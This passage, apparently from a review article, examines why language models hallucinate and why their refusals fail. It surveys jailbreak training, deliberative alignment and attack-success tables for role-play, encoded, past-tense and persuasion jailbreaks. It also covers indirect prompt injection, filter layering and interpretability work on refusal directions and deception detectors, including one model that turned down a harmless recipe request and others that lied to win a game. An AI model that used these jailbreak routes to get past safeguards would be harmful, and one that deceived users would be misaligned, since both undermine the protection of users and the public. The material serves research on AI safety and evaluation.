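The methods differed more in their effects on other abilities. Han and colleagues tested the models on graduate-level science questions, mathematics and instruction-following. After jailbreak training with fixed targets, gpt-oss-20b scored below 10% on all three tests and refused far more harmless requests. The on-policy version kept much more of its ability. A model that can hardly answer anything gives few harmful answers, so the equal attack rates on gpt-oss-20b don't reflect the large difference in quality.

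They used the same method to teach models to volunteer safety warnings. The teacher received the question and a relevant safety fact, while the student received only the question. Training and test questions came from different subject areas. On-policy training beat training on fixed targets for two of three models and matched it for the third. However, the on-policy model did not always learn the intended response to a danger it recognised. When a user asked for a snack recipe with whole cherry tomatoes for a 20-month-old, it pointed out the choking hazard but declined to give a recipe, although the teacher's instructions were to help and include the warning.

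### Reasoning about written safety rules

In ordinary refusal training, a model has to infer the rule from examples, and many rules fit the same examples. In the earlier example of two curves through three points, stating "y = x²" would settle which curve was meant. Some developers therefore train models on the text of their safety rules and teach them to reason about those rules before answering. The model still has to learn from examples how to apply the rules, and that learning can also generalise imperfectly.

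*Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how OpenAI trained its o-series reasoning models to follow safety rules. The company started with a reasoning model that had received no safety training. It put the relevant rules in the prompt, had a model write out its reasoning and answer, and then trained on these responses with the rules removed from the prompt, so that the model had to learn the rules themselves. It then used reinforcement learning, with scores from a reward model that could see the rules.

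OpenAI reports that its o1 model resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o and also refused fewer harmless requests. Improvement on both is evidence that o1 is better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, and not only more cautious. In a published example, o1 decodes an encoded request, finds the rule that applies and refuses. GPT-4 often failed on this kind of input in 2023, but here the model's ability to decode the text helps safety instead of undermining it.

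This training still had limited reach. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that rewording harmful requests in the past tense worked at least once in 20 attempts for 78% of requests to o1-preview and 84% of those to o1-mini, though some of the answers were too general to be much use to an attacker. When the attack succeeded, the summary of the model's reasoning often included a note that the request might be harmful, but the model misapplied the safety rule and answered because the question was about history.

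Wang and colleagues made a more controlled comparison. They trained the same base models on the same harmful requests, either with direct refusals or with reasoning based on safety guidelines. The numbers are attack success rates:

| Type of prompt | 8B, refusals | 8B, reasoning | 70B, refusals | 70B, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 3.5% | 0% | 1.5% | 0% |
| Role play | 45.5% | 4% | 70% | 4% |
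| Pretended secret code | 58% | 0% | 94.5% | 0% |
| Past tense | 50% | 17% | 40% | 19% |
| Persuasion | 92% | 44% | 72% | 38% |

The two methods hardly differ on plain requests, so testing only those would have missed nearly all of the benefit. The helpfulness tests covered coding, mathematics and tool use, so they barely measured whether the models refuse harmless requests that look harmful.

A further experiment with a smaller training set shows that a model can recognise harm and still comply. Training the 8B model to reason step by step cut the success rate of the pretended code from 50% to 2.5%, but that of role play only from 31.5% to 30%. In one role-play case, the model called the request concerning and then complied because the prompt asked it to. Adding a step in which the model assessed the safety of its own reasoning lowered the role-play rate to 11%, and requiring the final answer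 to follow that assessment lowered it to 4.5%. Better recognition was evidently not enough for these prompts, and the model also needed training on what to do when an instruction conflicted with a safety rule, as the competing-objectives account would predict.

Another advantage of written rules is that developers can add one without retraining the model. An automated attack that keeps rewriting its prompts succeeded against the 70B reasoning model 58% of the time, often by setting up fictional roles. When Wang and colleagues added a guideline about such roles to the prompt, the rate fell to 4%. The same guideline reduced the refusal-trained model's rate only from 94% to 84%. The researchers wrote the guideline after seeing which attacks worked, so the reasoning model did not have to recognise an unforeseen danger. It did apply a new general instruction to many cases, which the refusal-trained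 model mostly failed to do.

Other methods were sometimes more robust than reasoning. When Wang and colleagues applied reasoning to a version of Llama 3 8B that already had safety training, persuasion succeeded 26% of the time, down from 32%. Two methods that train a model's internal representations directly reduced this to 4% and 2%. *Self-Guided Adaptive Safety Alignment* (2025) cites assessments in which stronger reasoning alone did not remove the risk of jailbreaks.

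## Tests of released models

Training experiments can show that a cause of failure exists, but they can't measure how much it matters in the chatbots people use. If imperfect generalisation explains those chatbots' failures, they should be most common where the training data contained the least relevant material. Outsiders without access to that data have to use rough substitutes, such as how famous a person is, or work with smaller models whose data they control.

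### How often a fact appears

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, took the second route to test the theorem that ties hallucination to the singleton rate. They began with very simple models that predict each item in a list from the item before it. They trained each model on 10,000 examples, each a film fact listing an actor, co-star, film, director, genre and year. They varied the singleton rate from 0% to 100% by repeating some facts more than others. As the singleton rate rose, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%.

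A perfectly calibrated model should have hallucinated more than that, because the theorem's lower bound is roughly the singleton rate minus the model's miscalibration. At a singleton rate of 100%, a hallucination rate of 50% requires miscalibration of at least about 50%. Miscalibration did rise with the singleton rate in these models. Because every run used 10,000 examples, raising the singleton rate made facts rarer and also gave the model more different facts to learn.

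Miao and Kearns then fine-tuned four older language models, two versions of T5 and two of GPT-2, on invented biographies. Models trained on data with fewer singletons again hallucinated less. Making a model overconfident could also lower the hallucination rate. In one run with the smallest T5, at a singleton rate of about 28%, the researchers repeated a random 5% of the examples ten times near the end of training. Hallucination fell by about 40%, while accuracy on direct questions hardly changed. In GPT-2, whose general design is closer to that of current chatbots, late repetition increased hallucination, and early repetition reduced it by only 8 to 10%.

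Repetition reduces hallucination by making the model generate the repeated facts more often and the half-learned ones less often. This helps much less when a user's question sets the topic than when the topic is left to the model, as it was in this measure of hallucination.

The theorem in Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) gives a separate bound for each type of fact, such as article references or social media posts, so a released model's errors should cluster in the types with many singletons. Anyone with the training data could estimate these error rates by counting singletons, provided that the model is well calibrated. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) states this condition explicitly. Post-training often weakens calibration and can teach a model to abstain, so the counts would be a less reliable guide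 to a finished chatbot than to a pretrained model.

### Errors about facts the model knows

If a model states a fact correctly when asked for it directly but gets it wrong in another question, the fact's rarity alone can't explain the error. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, built a test called TrapQA to look for such errors. Its larger part has 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question gives a description that fits both scientists, then adds a fact that rules one out. They illustrate this with a physicist who contributed to modern physics but did not formulate special relativity, with Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein as the options. A model may pick Einstein because text often links him with relativity.

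The researchers also asked each model two separate questions about the deciding fact, one for each scientist. No model could search the web. In the main version the prompt gave only the two names, so a model guessing at random would be wrong half the time:

| Model and setting | Error rate, all questions | Error rate, both facts known | Error rate, at least one fact missed | Share of errors with both facts known |
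|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low reasoning | 2.5% | 2.0% | 19.1% | 78% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high reasoning | 3.2% | 2.6% | 27.3% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high reasoning | 6.2% | 2.6% | 28.9% | 36% |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 10.3% | 6.3% | 37.2% | 53% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning | 10.6% | 6.0% | 27.9% | 45% |
| GPT-5.2, low reasoning | 11.8% | 7.9% | 34.5% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low reasoning | 23.9% | 19.0% | 39.7% | 61% |
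| DeepSeek V3.2, no reasoning | 37.2% | 34.5% | 41.3% | 55% |

In six of the eight configurations, the model had answered both separate questions correctly in more than half of the cases it got wrong. It had missed both in at most 5.5% of them. Missing knowledge still made errors much more likely. GPT-5.2 with high reasoning was wrong about six times as often when it had missed at least one of the facts as when it had answered both questions correctly.

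When the prompt included full profiles of both scientists, six configurations made no errors, and the worst, DeepSeek without reasoning, was wrong on 3.4% of questions. The models can evidently compare two sets of facts in the prompt, but they have more trouble recalling the facts and comparing them in the same answer. Reasoning before answering helped Claude and DeepSeek greatly, perhaps because it let them write the facts down first, but it helped GPT-5.2 only slightly and Gemini not at all.

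Gemini's low error rates are somewhat suspect because Hu and colleagues used Gemini to write the questions. All the models are also several generations old. The test can't measure how often a model would have abstained, because every question forced a choice between two names. The researchers also don't offer it as an estimate of how common such errors are in ordinary use.

The errors are hard to detect from the model's own uncertainty. Hu and colleagues tried three uncertainty-based detectors on answers from Llama 3.1 8B, which scored between 0.53 and 0.58 at telling wrong answers from right ones, where chance gives 0.5. The ask-twice safeguard that Kalai and colleagues tested would probably miss many of these errors.

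### Shortcuts that outweigh the prompt

TrapQA's other 500 questions are about everyday choices, and the prompt itself contains the information that decides the answer. In the motivating example, a person wants to go to a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommend walking, although the car has to be there. In one actual test question, an inspector is waiting to check a trailer's brakes, and the user asks whether to tow the trailer over or walk there without it.

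Gemini chose the wrong action on 3.6% of these questions, GPT on 8.8%, Claude on 16.2% and DeepSeek without reasoning on 36.4%. At least one of the four models failed on 211 of the 500 questions. Bad advice about a trailer is a confident error on an ordinary prompt, but whether it counts as a hallucination is debatable, since the model can give it without stating anything false.

Hu and colleagues explain both kinds of error by shortcut associations. In their account, a prompt contains cues, such as "50 metres" and "car wash", and each cue k suggests a task t, such as choosing how to cover a short distance or getting a car cleaned. The frequency of a pair in the pretraining data is

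π(k, t) = π(k)·π(t|k)

which is how common the cue is, multiplied by how often the task goes with it. Write (k\*, t\*) for the pair that leads to the right answer y\*, and (k_s, t_s) for a more frequent pair that leads to the shortcut answer y_s. For a prompt z, they derive approximately

P(y_s|z) / P(y\*|z) ≥ [π(k_s, t_s) / π(k\*, t\*)] × [P(y_s|z, k_s, t_s) / P(y\*|z, k\*, t\*)] ≥ 1

If the short-distance pair is nine times as common in the corpus as the car-wash pair, and each pair leads to its own answer with equal confidence, the model is about nine times as likely to answer "walk" as "drive".

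The formula depends on the strong assumptions that only the two pairs matter, that each leads almost exclusively to its own answer, and that the shortcut produces its answer at least as confidently as the correct pair does. The most important assumption is that the rest of the prompt does not change the relative weight of the two cues or the two tasks. The conclusion follows almost immediately from these assumptions, because if context has no influence, frequency must determine the answer.

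Taken literally, the formula also predicts too many errors. It implies that a model will prefer the shortcut on every question where the shortcut pair is more frequent, yet even DeepSeek answered 64% of the everyday questions correctly. Hu and colleagues accept that context often helps, and they also describe a weaker version in which the prompt can shift the weights by a limited factor. In the car-wash example, a prompt that favours the right cue by a factor of 5 would leave the shortcut ahead by 9 to 5, while a factor of 20 would put the right answer ahead. They expect the strong assumption to hold when the two cues rarely appeared together in pretraining and the model therefore never learned which one matters.

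In the researchers' own test of frequency, the model erred less often in all eight configurations when the wrong answer was the more famous of the two scientists. This was surprising because famous scientists appear in more text, so if frequency alone created the shortcuts, models should often pick the more famous scientist by mistake. The researchers scored fame using the views, length and external links of each scientist's Wikipedia page. For Claude with low reasoning, the error rate was 17% when the wrong answer was the more famous scientist and 34% when it was not. Error rates were also lower when at least one of the scientists was among the most famous 1%.

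A likely reason is that models know more about famous people and can rule them out more easily. This fits the prediction that errors are more common where there is little training data, and it counts against the simplest reading of the shortcut formula. Hu and colleagues conclude that the shortcuts must link particular people with particular attributes, such as awards or institutions. They did not measure how often any such link appears in a training corpus, and they say they can't identify frequency as the cause of each error.

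The TrapQA results refute the idea that models state falsehoods only when they lack the facts. They also count against any version of the distance claim that measures distance by topic or wording, because the questions are in plain English and the models know most of the facts. But they are consistent with describing a language model as a fitted mapping. A function fitted to examples can carry a frequent pattern into a case where the pattern doesn't hold, as the models did when they linked Paris with Java. Hu and colleagues present their theory as a way for hallucination to arise through generalisation error. They emphasise cases where two cues rarely occurred together, which is a gap in what the training data cover even if each cue is familiar.

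This explanation is hard to test, because after the fact almost any error can be described as an unfamiliar combination of familiar parts. A fair test would count the combinations in a public corpus before anyone asks the questions. The results with full profiles suggest that such a count would explain only part of the errors. Adding the profiles nearly eliminated the errors, even though the pair of scientists remained just as unusual a combination. That points to one of the rival explanations, a failure to use known facts.

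### Wrong answers and abstentions in the newest models

TrapQA doesn't let a model decline. For that, the most useful current figures come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall in areas such as law, health, business and software engineering, run by a company that compares AI models. Models may abstain, and the company publishes three numbers for each:

- Accuracy is the share of all questions answered correctly.
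- The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of wrong answers, partial answers and abstentions together. Correctly answered questions don't enter into it.
- The net score runs from −100 to 100 and is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. It is the same as a one-point penalty for errors.

The second of these is easy to misread. A hallucination rate of 69% does not mean that 69% of a model's answers are false. If a is accuracy and h is the hallucination rate, the share of all questions that the model gets wrong is

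h·(1 − a)

Two leading models show how much this matters. Artificial Analysis lists Claude Fable 5.1 with an accuracy of 68% and a net score of 46, and Gemini 4 Carbon with a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%. The other figures in this table follow from those by arithmetic, so they are approximate:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 69% |
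| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 11% |

Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy in the list, but it gives more than four times as many wrong answers as Carbon. At its present hallucination rate, it would need an accuracy of about 93% to make as few errors. The two models therefore differ mainly in how they respond to questions they can't answer correctly.

Some models have very low hallucination rates even though they store few facts. The lowest rate on an earlier version of Artificial Analysis's list was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, which has about a billion parameters. A model that small can't store many obscure facts, so it must have declined to answer nearly every question it would have got wrong. The lowest rate on the newer list is 4%, for Gemini 4 Argon. It is hard to judge either model's usefulness from these rates without also knowing its accuracy.

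**Has more knowledge brought fewer confident errors?** The ratio of right to wrong answers has risen a lot over the past year. When the test came out in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that frontier models scored only slightly above 0, or about one wrong answer for every right one. Fable 5.1 now gives about three right answers for every wrong one, and Carbon gives about 13. The true improvement may be larger, because Artificial Analysis has since removed questions that had become too easy.

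More recent comparisons between successive models are less encouraging. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 compares Mythos 5.1 with its predecessor, Mythos 5, on factual questions answered without search. The newer model abstained less and gave more right answers, but also more wrong ones. Its net score was slightly lower, although the difference was within the margin of error. In July 2026, Anthropic also reported a surprising number of cases in which Claude Opus 5 confidently stated an answer it was unsure about.

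OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer factual errors than GPT-5.6 Sol on conversations that users had flagged as containing mistakes, and repeated the flagged mistakes much less often. This selection somewhat favours the new model, because earlier models made all the flagged mistakes, and a new model that makes different ones will look better on the measure of repeated mistakes.

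Models' knowledge has kept rising with the newest releases. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first for accuracy on the same test and GPT-6.2 Astra second. Knowing more leaves a model fewer questions to get wrong, but on this evidence it doesn't reliably make the model more willing to abstain when it doesn't know the answer. That fits the idea that the amount a model has learned and the reward for guessing are separate causes of wrong answers. Comparing releases can't establish this, because developers change the data, the model and the rewards together.

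### How hard the newest systems are to jailbreak

For jailbreaks, the most informative outside tests measure how much effort an attack takes. The UK government's AI Security Institute tries to break new systems before others do. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) describes safeguards as improving, with a 40-fold difference between models for some kinds of harmful request. Computer Weekly reported that the time the institute's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak, a method that works across many harmful requests, rose from minutes to several hours over a few generations of models. The testers still got past the safeguards of every system they tested.

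The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (May 2026) describes a similar result from a later visit to the institute, where testers had recently needed about six hours to get hacking tips from the newest version of ChatGPT.

Two months later, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, compared the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack, and the testers found no universal jailbreak for either below an estimated $14,000. The testers did jailbreak Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the costs differed more than a hundredfold across the four models.

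These tests can't establish that refusal training generalises far better in some models than in others, because the attacks targeted whole systems, and a modern system contains more than one model. OpenAI describes three layers of protection: the refusals trained into the model, separate classifiers that detect harmful use, and later detection of abusive accounts. For GPT-5.6 it added classifiers that read the main model's internal activations. Such classifiers can stop a request or a response whether or not the main model would have refused.

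An attack then succeeds only if every layer fails:

P(success) = P(model complies) × P(filters miss it, given that the model complies)

Suppose one model complies with 50% of attacks and its filters miss 1% of those, while another complies with 1% and its filters miss half of those. Both systems fail on 0.5% of attacks. An outside tester who sees only the final result can't distinguish the two systems, although the second model has generalised its refusals far better.

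Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, so they are the same fitted mapping. Fable adds stricter safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, and Anthropic limits Mythos to vetted users. In its standard safety tests, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. It had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1. These findings concern different kinds of harm, so they don't conflict, but a reader who saw only the second might overestimate what the model itself had learned. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the current versions follow the same arrangement.

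On its website, Anthropic places safety instructions before each conversation. These instructions improved Mythos 5.1's handling of harmful requests without changing the model's parameters.

Imperfect generalisation can also explain jailbreaks that get past filters, because the classifiers are usually fitted to examples too. They miss some attacks and block some harmless requests. Anthropic accepts that Fable 5.1's classifiers still block some harmless requests, having chosen a wider safety margin while it works on their accuracy. As with hallucination detectors, a filter helps less if it fails on the same inputs as the model. Suppose 10% of attacks get past the model and 5% get past the filter. If the failures are independent, 0.5% get past both, but if every attack that gets past the filter also gets past the model, 5% do.

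Testers have to switch the filters off to learn how a model's refusals generalise. OpenAI did this for GPT-6 Astra and attacked it in two ways. The first used a fixed set of prompts about biology, violence and cybersecurity, written by other models instructed to jailbreak earlier GPT models. Half of these prompts came from an attacker that had produced none of Astra's training data. In the second, automated attackers conversed with the model and adapted to its replies. These attackers were also not used in training, and OpenAI describes them as quite different from those that were.

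Astra did better than its predecessors on both. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests on a set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the best evidence from a released model that training against some attackers can protect against others. The size of the gap is harder to interpret, because the cyber comparison may have the same bias as the fixed tests. In those tests, the attackers had aimed their prompts at earlier models, so OpenAI expected the earlier models to score poorly.

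A refusal rate of 91.5% is also an average. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker would succeed at least once in ten attempts about 59% of the time. OpenAI's adaptive test accounts for this by counting the model as successful only if it gives no harmful help in any of the attacker's attempts.

The choice of attacker matters a lot for indirect prompt injection, a related attack in which someone hides instructions in a web page or document that the model will read. In OpenAI's internal tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of these attacks per query. At that rate, at least one of 15 independent attempts would succeed about 3% of the time. The security company Gray Swan tested a version of Astra with safeguards on, using attacks it had collected itself. It estimated that an attacker would succeed within 15 attempts in 8.5% of scenarios, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6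 Sol. Gray Swan's attacks succeeded more often than OpenAI's even with safeguards on, though the comparison is rough because the two tests used different scenarios.

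## Measurements inside the model

Researchers who have a model's parameters can examine its activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. They can look there for signs that the model detected the harm in a request it complied with, or that it lacked the real date when it made one up. Tests that use only the model's outputs can't show whether these signs were present.

### How researchers read and change activations

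For every token, each layer of a language model passes a list of activations to the next layer. Many properties of a text correspond roughly to a direction in this space of numbers. To find the direction for a property such as harmfulness, researchers run the model on texts with and without it and subtract the averages:

v = (mean of h over texts with the property) − (mean of h over texts without it)

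Here h is the list of activations at a chosen layer and token. Researchers scale v to length 1 and use the dot product h·v to measure how strongly a new text shows the property. Suppose each token had only two activations, and harmful requests averaged (4, 1) and harmless ones (1, 1). The scaled v would be (1, 0). A new request with activations (3, 5) would score 3, closer to the harmful average of 4 than to the harmless average of 1.

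A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on activations for the same purpose. Both methods need labelled examples. Sparse autoencoders, the dictionary method described earlier, find recurring patterns (features) without labels. People or other models then name each feature based on the texts that activate it.

These methods show what information the activations contain, but not whether the model uses it. Kadali and Papalexakis (2026), in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, say this about their own results: a layer that clearly separates jailbreaks from ordinary prompts need not cause the jailbreak. To test for a cause, researchers change the activations while the model runs. Steering adds a multiple of a direction d:

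h_new = h + αd

If adding αd to h changes the output, and adding random vectors of the same size doesn't, then d can influence the output. It may still play little part in normal use, especially if α has to be very large. Ablation, which removes whatever part of h lies along d, tests d's normal role more directly because it takes away only what was already there.

### Signals for known and unknown names

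Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for a signal that a model has no facts about something. They asked two of Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then scored each feature on the last token of the name:

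s = (share of known names that activate it) − (share of unknown names that activate it)

They reversed the subtraction for unknown names. They ranked each feature by its lowest score across the four kinds of name, so a feature that worked only for cities would rank low.

The best features distinguished known names from unknown ones for all four kinds. In the smaller model, one feature was active on "Michael Jordan" and "Yellow Submarine", and another on "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine". Each altered name looks almost the same as the real one, so the features can't depend on wording alone. The unknown-name features were also active more often on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, and the known-name features were active less often.

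Steering showed that these features can control whether the model declines to answer. Ferrando and colleagues asked the chat version of the smaller model 100 questions about unknown names. When they boosted the unknown-name feature, the model declined nearly all of them, and when they removed the feature's direction from the model's weights, it declined far fewer. Boosting the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly across the 100 questions, though in one example it made the model invent facts about a non-existent player. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter model and in Llama 3.1 8B. The steering was strong, about twice the size of the model's normal activations.

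These features were already in the pretrained model, before any training to decline, so post-training had apparently attached "I don't know" to an existing signal. This would help explain why the models that Kang and colleagues fine-tuned could learn to abstain on new unfamiliar questions. The signal also affects recall. When the unknown-name feature was boosted, later parts of the model attended less to the name when looking up facts.

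*Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration* later tested this work on Qwen3.6-27B, a much larger reasoning model, and found more support for the results on reading features than for those on steering them. The best single feature gave a known name a higher score than an unknown one 81% of the time, and a simple probe did so 89% of the time. Steering that feature, however, did not change how well the model's refusals matched its knowledge.

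### A default of declining

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how such signals might act together in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They approximated the model with a second network of 30 million features, mapped which features raised or lowered others on a particular prompt, and then tested the map by changing activations in the original model.

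Asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, an invented or at least obscure name, the model apologised and declined. The map suggested these steps:

1. Any question to the assistant activates "can't answer" features, so declining is the default.
2. An unfamiliar name activates them further.
3. A familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, activates "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" features.
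4. With the default suppressed, the features for sports determine the answer.

When the researchers boosted the "known answer" features on the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. When they inhibited the same features on the Jordan question, it sometimes gave uncertain replies.

This mechanism can fail when the model recognises a name but doesn't know the answer. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. It declined when asked for one by Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher and one of the study's authors. Several of the "known answer" features were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan. Strongly inhibiting these features eventually made the model decline.

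An example with invented numbers shows how this can go wrong. Suppose the model has a default push of 1 towards declining, and recognising a name with strength r subtracts 2r, so the model declines when 1 − 2r is positive. For Batkin, r = 0 and the result is 1, so the model declines. For Jordan, r = 1 and the result is −1, so it answers. For Karpathy, r = 0.6 and the result is −0.2, so it answers even though it lacks the fact. A stricter threshold would prevent this error but would also make the model decline some questions it could answer correctly.

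This is a plausible case of a learned rule that usually works. For most names in training, recognising the person and knowing basic facts about them probably went together, and the rule fails when the model recognises a name but doesn't know the facts. Lindsey and colleagues did not examine the training data, so they can't confirm that the rule came from there. The circuit also doesn't account for the kind of error TrapQA found, in which a model recognises both scientists, knows the deciding fact about each and still picks the wrong one.

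The map is also incomplete. Boosting the "unknown name" features did not make the model decline the Jordan question, and the changes that worked were large compared with normal activations. Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they chose their examples from these successes. The Karpathy case shows that this kind of hallucination occurs, but not how often.

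### Uncertainty and confident errors

Ferrando and colleagues also looked for a signal about the particular answer, beyond whether the model recognises the subject of the question. They removed the questions that a chat model declined and compared its activations just before right and wrong answers. The best feature in a small Gemma model was more active before a wrong answer than before a right one in 73% of comparisons, where chance gives 50%. In ordinary text, the same feature is active when information is undisclosed or unknown, such as the cause of a fire still under investigation. The model therefore seems to reuse a concept learned from its training text to represent gaps in its own knowledge.

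*The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) argues that simple probes are enough to read the signal, because it is mainly a difference between two averages, as in the formula for v. A probe's accuracy depends heavily on which layer it reads, so a probe that does well at the best layer may do worse at one chosen in advance.

Probes can be more accurate than the model's own answers, and some researchers have taken this as evidence that models lie. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) distinguished three sources of disagreement between probes and answers, which they called confabulation, deception and heterogeneity. In many cases, the probe did better simply because it was better calibrated on uncertain questions. Such a probe gives developers useful information about errors, but its greater accuracy does not imply that the model lied.

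A signal that is right in 73% of comparisons fails in the other 27%, where the wrong answer looks no more uncertain than the right one. Confident errors are the hardest for this approach to catch, since a model that has learned something false is unlikely to treat it as unknown. In *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, a small replication posted on a forum, the model was asked in Arabic about the Eiffel Tower and confidently placed it in Dubai. The recognition features still worked as usual, because the model did recognise the tower. The post-trained models in *The Alignment Paradox* gave many wrong answers at a probability of 0.95 or more, which suggests that confident errors are not rare.

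### "Shameless guesses"

In the Astral Codex Ten blog post *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations*, Scott Alexander makes the stronger claim that a hallucinating model gives its best guess while knowing that it is probably wrong. He compares the model to a pupil who writes "John Smith" on a history test because a tiny chance of being right is better than none. Training rewards right guesses and doesn't punish wrong ones, so the model always guesses, and companies then use post-training to reduce the guessing.

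His account of the incentive fits right-or-wrong scoring better than it fits pretraining. The pretraining loss, −log p̂, penalises a bad guess. If a model gives "Smith" a probability of 0.99 in a sentence where another surname follows, its loss is at least log 100 ≈ 4.6, but almost zero if "Smith" follows. Pretraining therefore rewards a model for spreading its probability over the possible surnames. A confident statement appears when the program samples one of them and the text continues as though it were a fact.

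The Batkin example supports his view that post-training has to suppress guessing. The same model declined to name Batkin's sport in the chat format, but when Lindsey and colleagues gave it an unfinished sentence about the sport without that format, it filled in "pickleball". However, a post-trained assistant may be nearly the reverse of a pupil who always guesses, because it may decline by default and guess only when something suppresses that default.

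As evidence that the model knows it is guessing, Alexander says that hallucinating models activate features related to deception and so fail a lie detector test. His source is probably *Representation Engineering* (2023), which he had discussed in an earlier post, *The Road To Honest AI*. He wrote there that the internal pattern for honesty weakens whenever models hallucinate.

*Representation Engineering* supports a much weaker conclusion. The researchers gave a model true statements with instructions to be honest or dishonest and extracted the direction that separated the two conditions. This direction distinguished the conditions in over 90% of new examples. They then built a lie detector by adding up the reversed honesty scores from 20 middle layers. The only evidence on hallucination is a one-sentence report that they observed the detector identifying deliberate falsehoods, hallucinations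 and misleading information. The paper doesn't report how often the detector responds to hallucinations or to true answers that the model is unsure of. The detector also reacted when the model discussed the consequences of lying, so a high score doesn't establish that a statement is a lie.

A better-documented result in the same paper comes from TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test built around common misconceptions. The researchers scored Llama 2 chat models in three ways: by which option the model found most probable as text, by asking it to rate how true each option was, and by reading an internal direction for truthfulness:

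| Model size | Most probable text | Model's own rating | Internal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 31.0% | 32.2% | 58.2% |
| 13 billion | 35.9% | 50.3% | 54.2% |
| 70 billion | 29.9% | 59.2% | 69.8% |

The paper attributes most of the gap to dishonesty, meaning that the model knowingly gives an answer that it represents as false. A simpler explanation, which requires no intention to deceive, is that a popular myth can be probable text even when the model has information against it. Asking for a truth rating recovered much of that information from the largest model, which supports the rival explanation that models fail to use known facts. This evidence concerns misconceptions rather than invented details that the model never knew.

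Other work gives reasons to distrust the label "deception". Dietze (2025) reports experiments in which models lied to win a game. Features that an automatic method had labelled as deception were rarely active during the lies, and steering more than 100 of them failed to prevent lying. If such features can be inactive during deliberate lies, their activity during a hallucination is poor evidence that the model is lying. The experiments used autoencoder features rather than the direction in *Representation Engineering*, so they cast more doubt on the labels than on that detector. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) observes that most earlier work mixes hallucination with intentional deception. Smith and Chughtai (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers can't yet check such a detector because they lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive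 or honest.

Alexander dropped an earlier title that called hallucinations lies, because the model has no better answer to hide. His milder claim is that many hallucinations are guesses and that the model often contains some sign that it is guessing. This agrees with the work on uncertainty, but it is wrong as a general account of hallucinations, because the model that put the Eiffel Tower in Dubai showed no such sign.

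### Harmfulness and refusal

Work on jailbreaks began with a similar search for a single direction. In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues found that removing one direction from a model's activations stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, and that adding the direction made it refuse harmless ones. These experiments left open whether the direction represented harm or only the act of refusing.

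In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found a direction in the model's activations for harmfulness at the last token of the user's request, and a different one for refusal at the end of the template text that follows it. Steering along the harmfulness direction made the model treat harmless requests as harmful, while steering along the refusal direction usually produced a refusal without changing whether the model judged the request harmful. A model can also internally judge a request harmless and still refuse it, as we would expect if the error behind a wrongful refusal came after recognition.

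Fine-tuning models to accept harmful requests also hardly changed the harmfulness signal. A model can therefore stop refusing harmful requests while still representing them differently from harmless ones. A detector built on this signal did about as well as, or better than, Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate model trained to filter unsafe text.

Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, measured both directions in successful jailbreaks. They took the directions from 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts and tested three classes of attack: giving the model a persona, rewording the request, and disguising it as computer code. In a late layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the classes produced different patterns:

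| Class of attack | Harm signal after the prompt | Refusal signal after the prompt | Both signals during the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona | Active | Suppressed | Strong |
| Rewording | Suppressed | Active | Strong |
| Code disguise | Suppressed | Suppressed | Moderate |

When a jailbreak uses a persona, the model represents the request as harmful but doesn't refuse, as one would expect if another trained aim outweighed refusal. The model at first fails to recognise a harmful request disguised in code. This fits mismatched generalisation, since the model understands the code well enough to answer but the harm signal doesn't extend to it.

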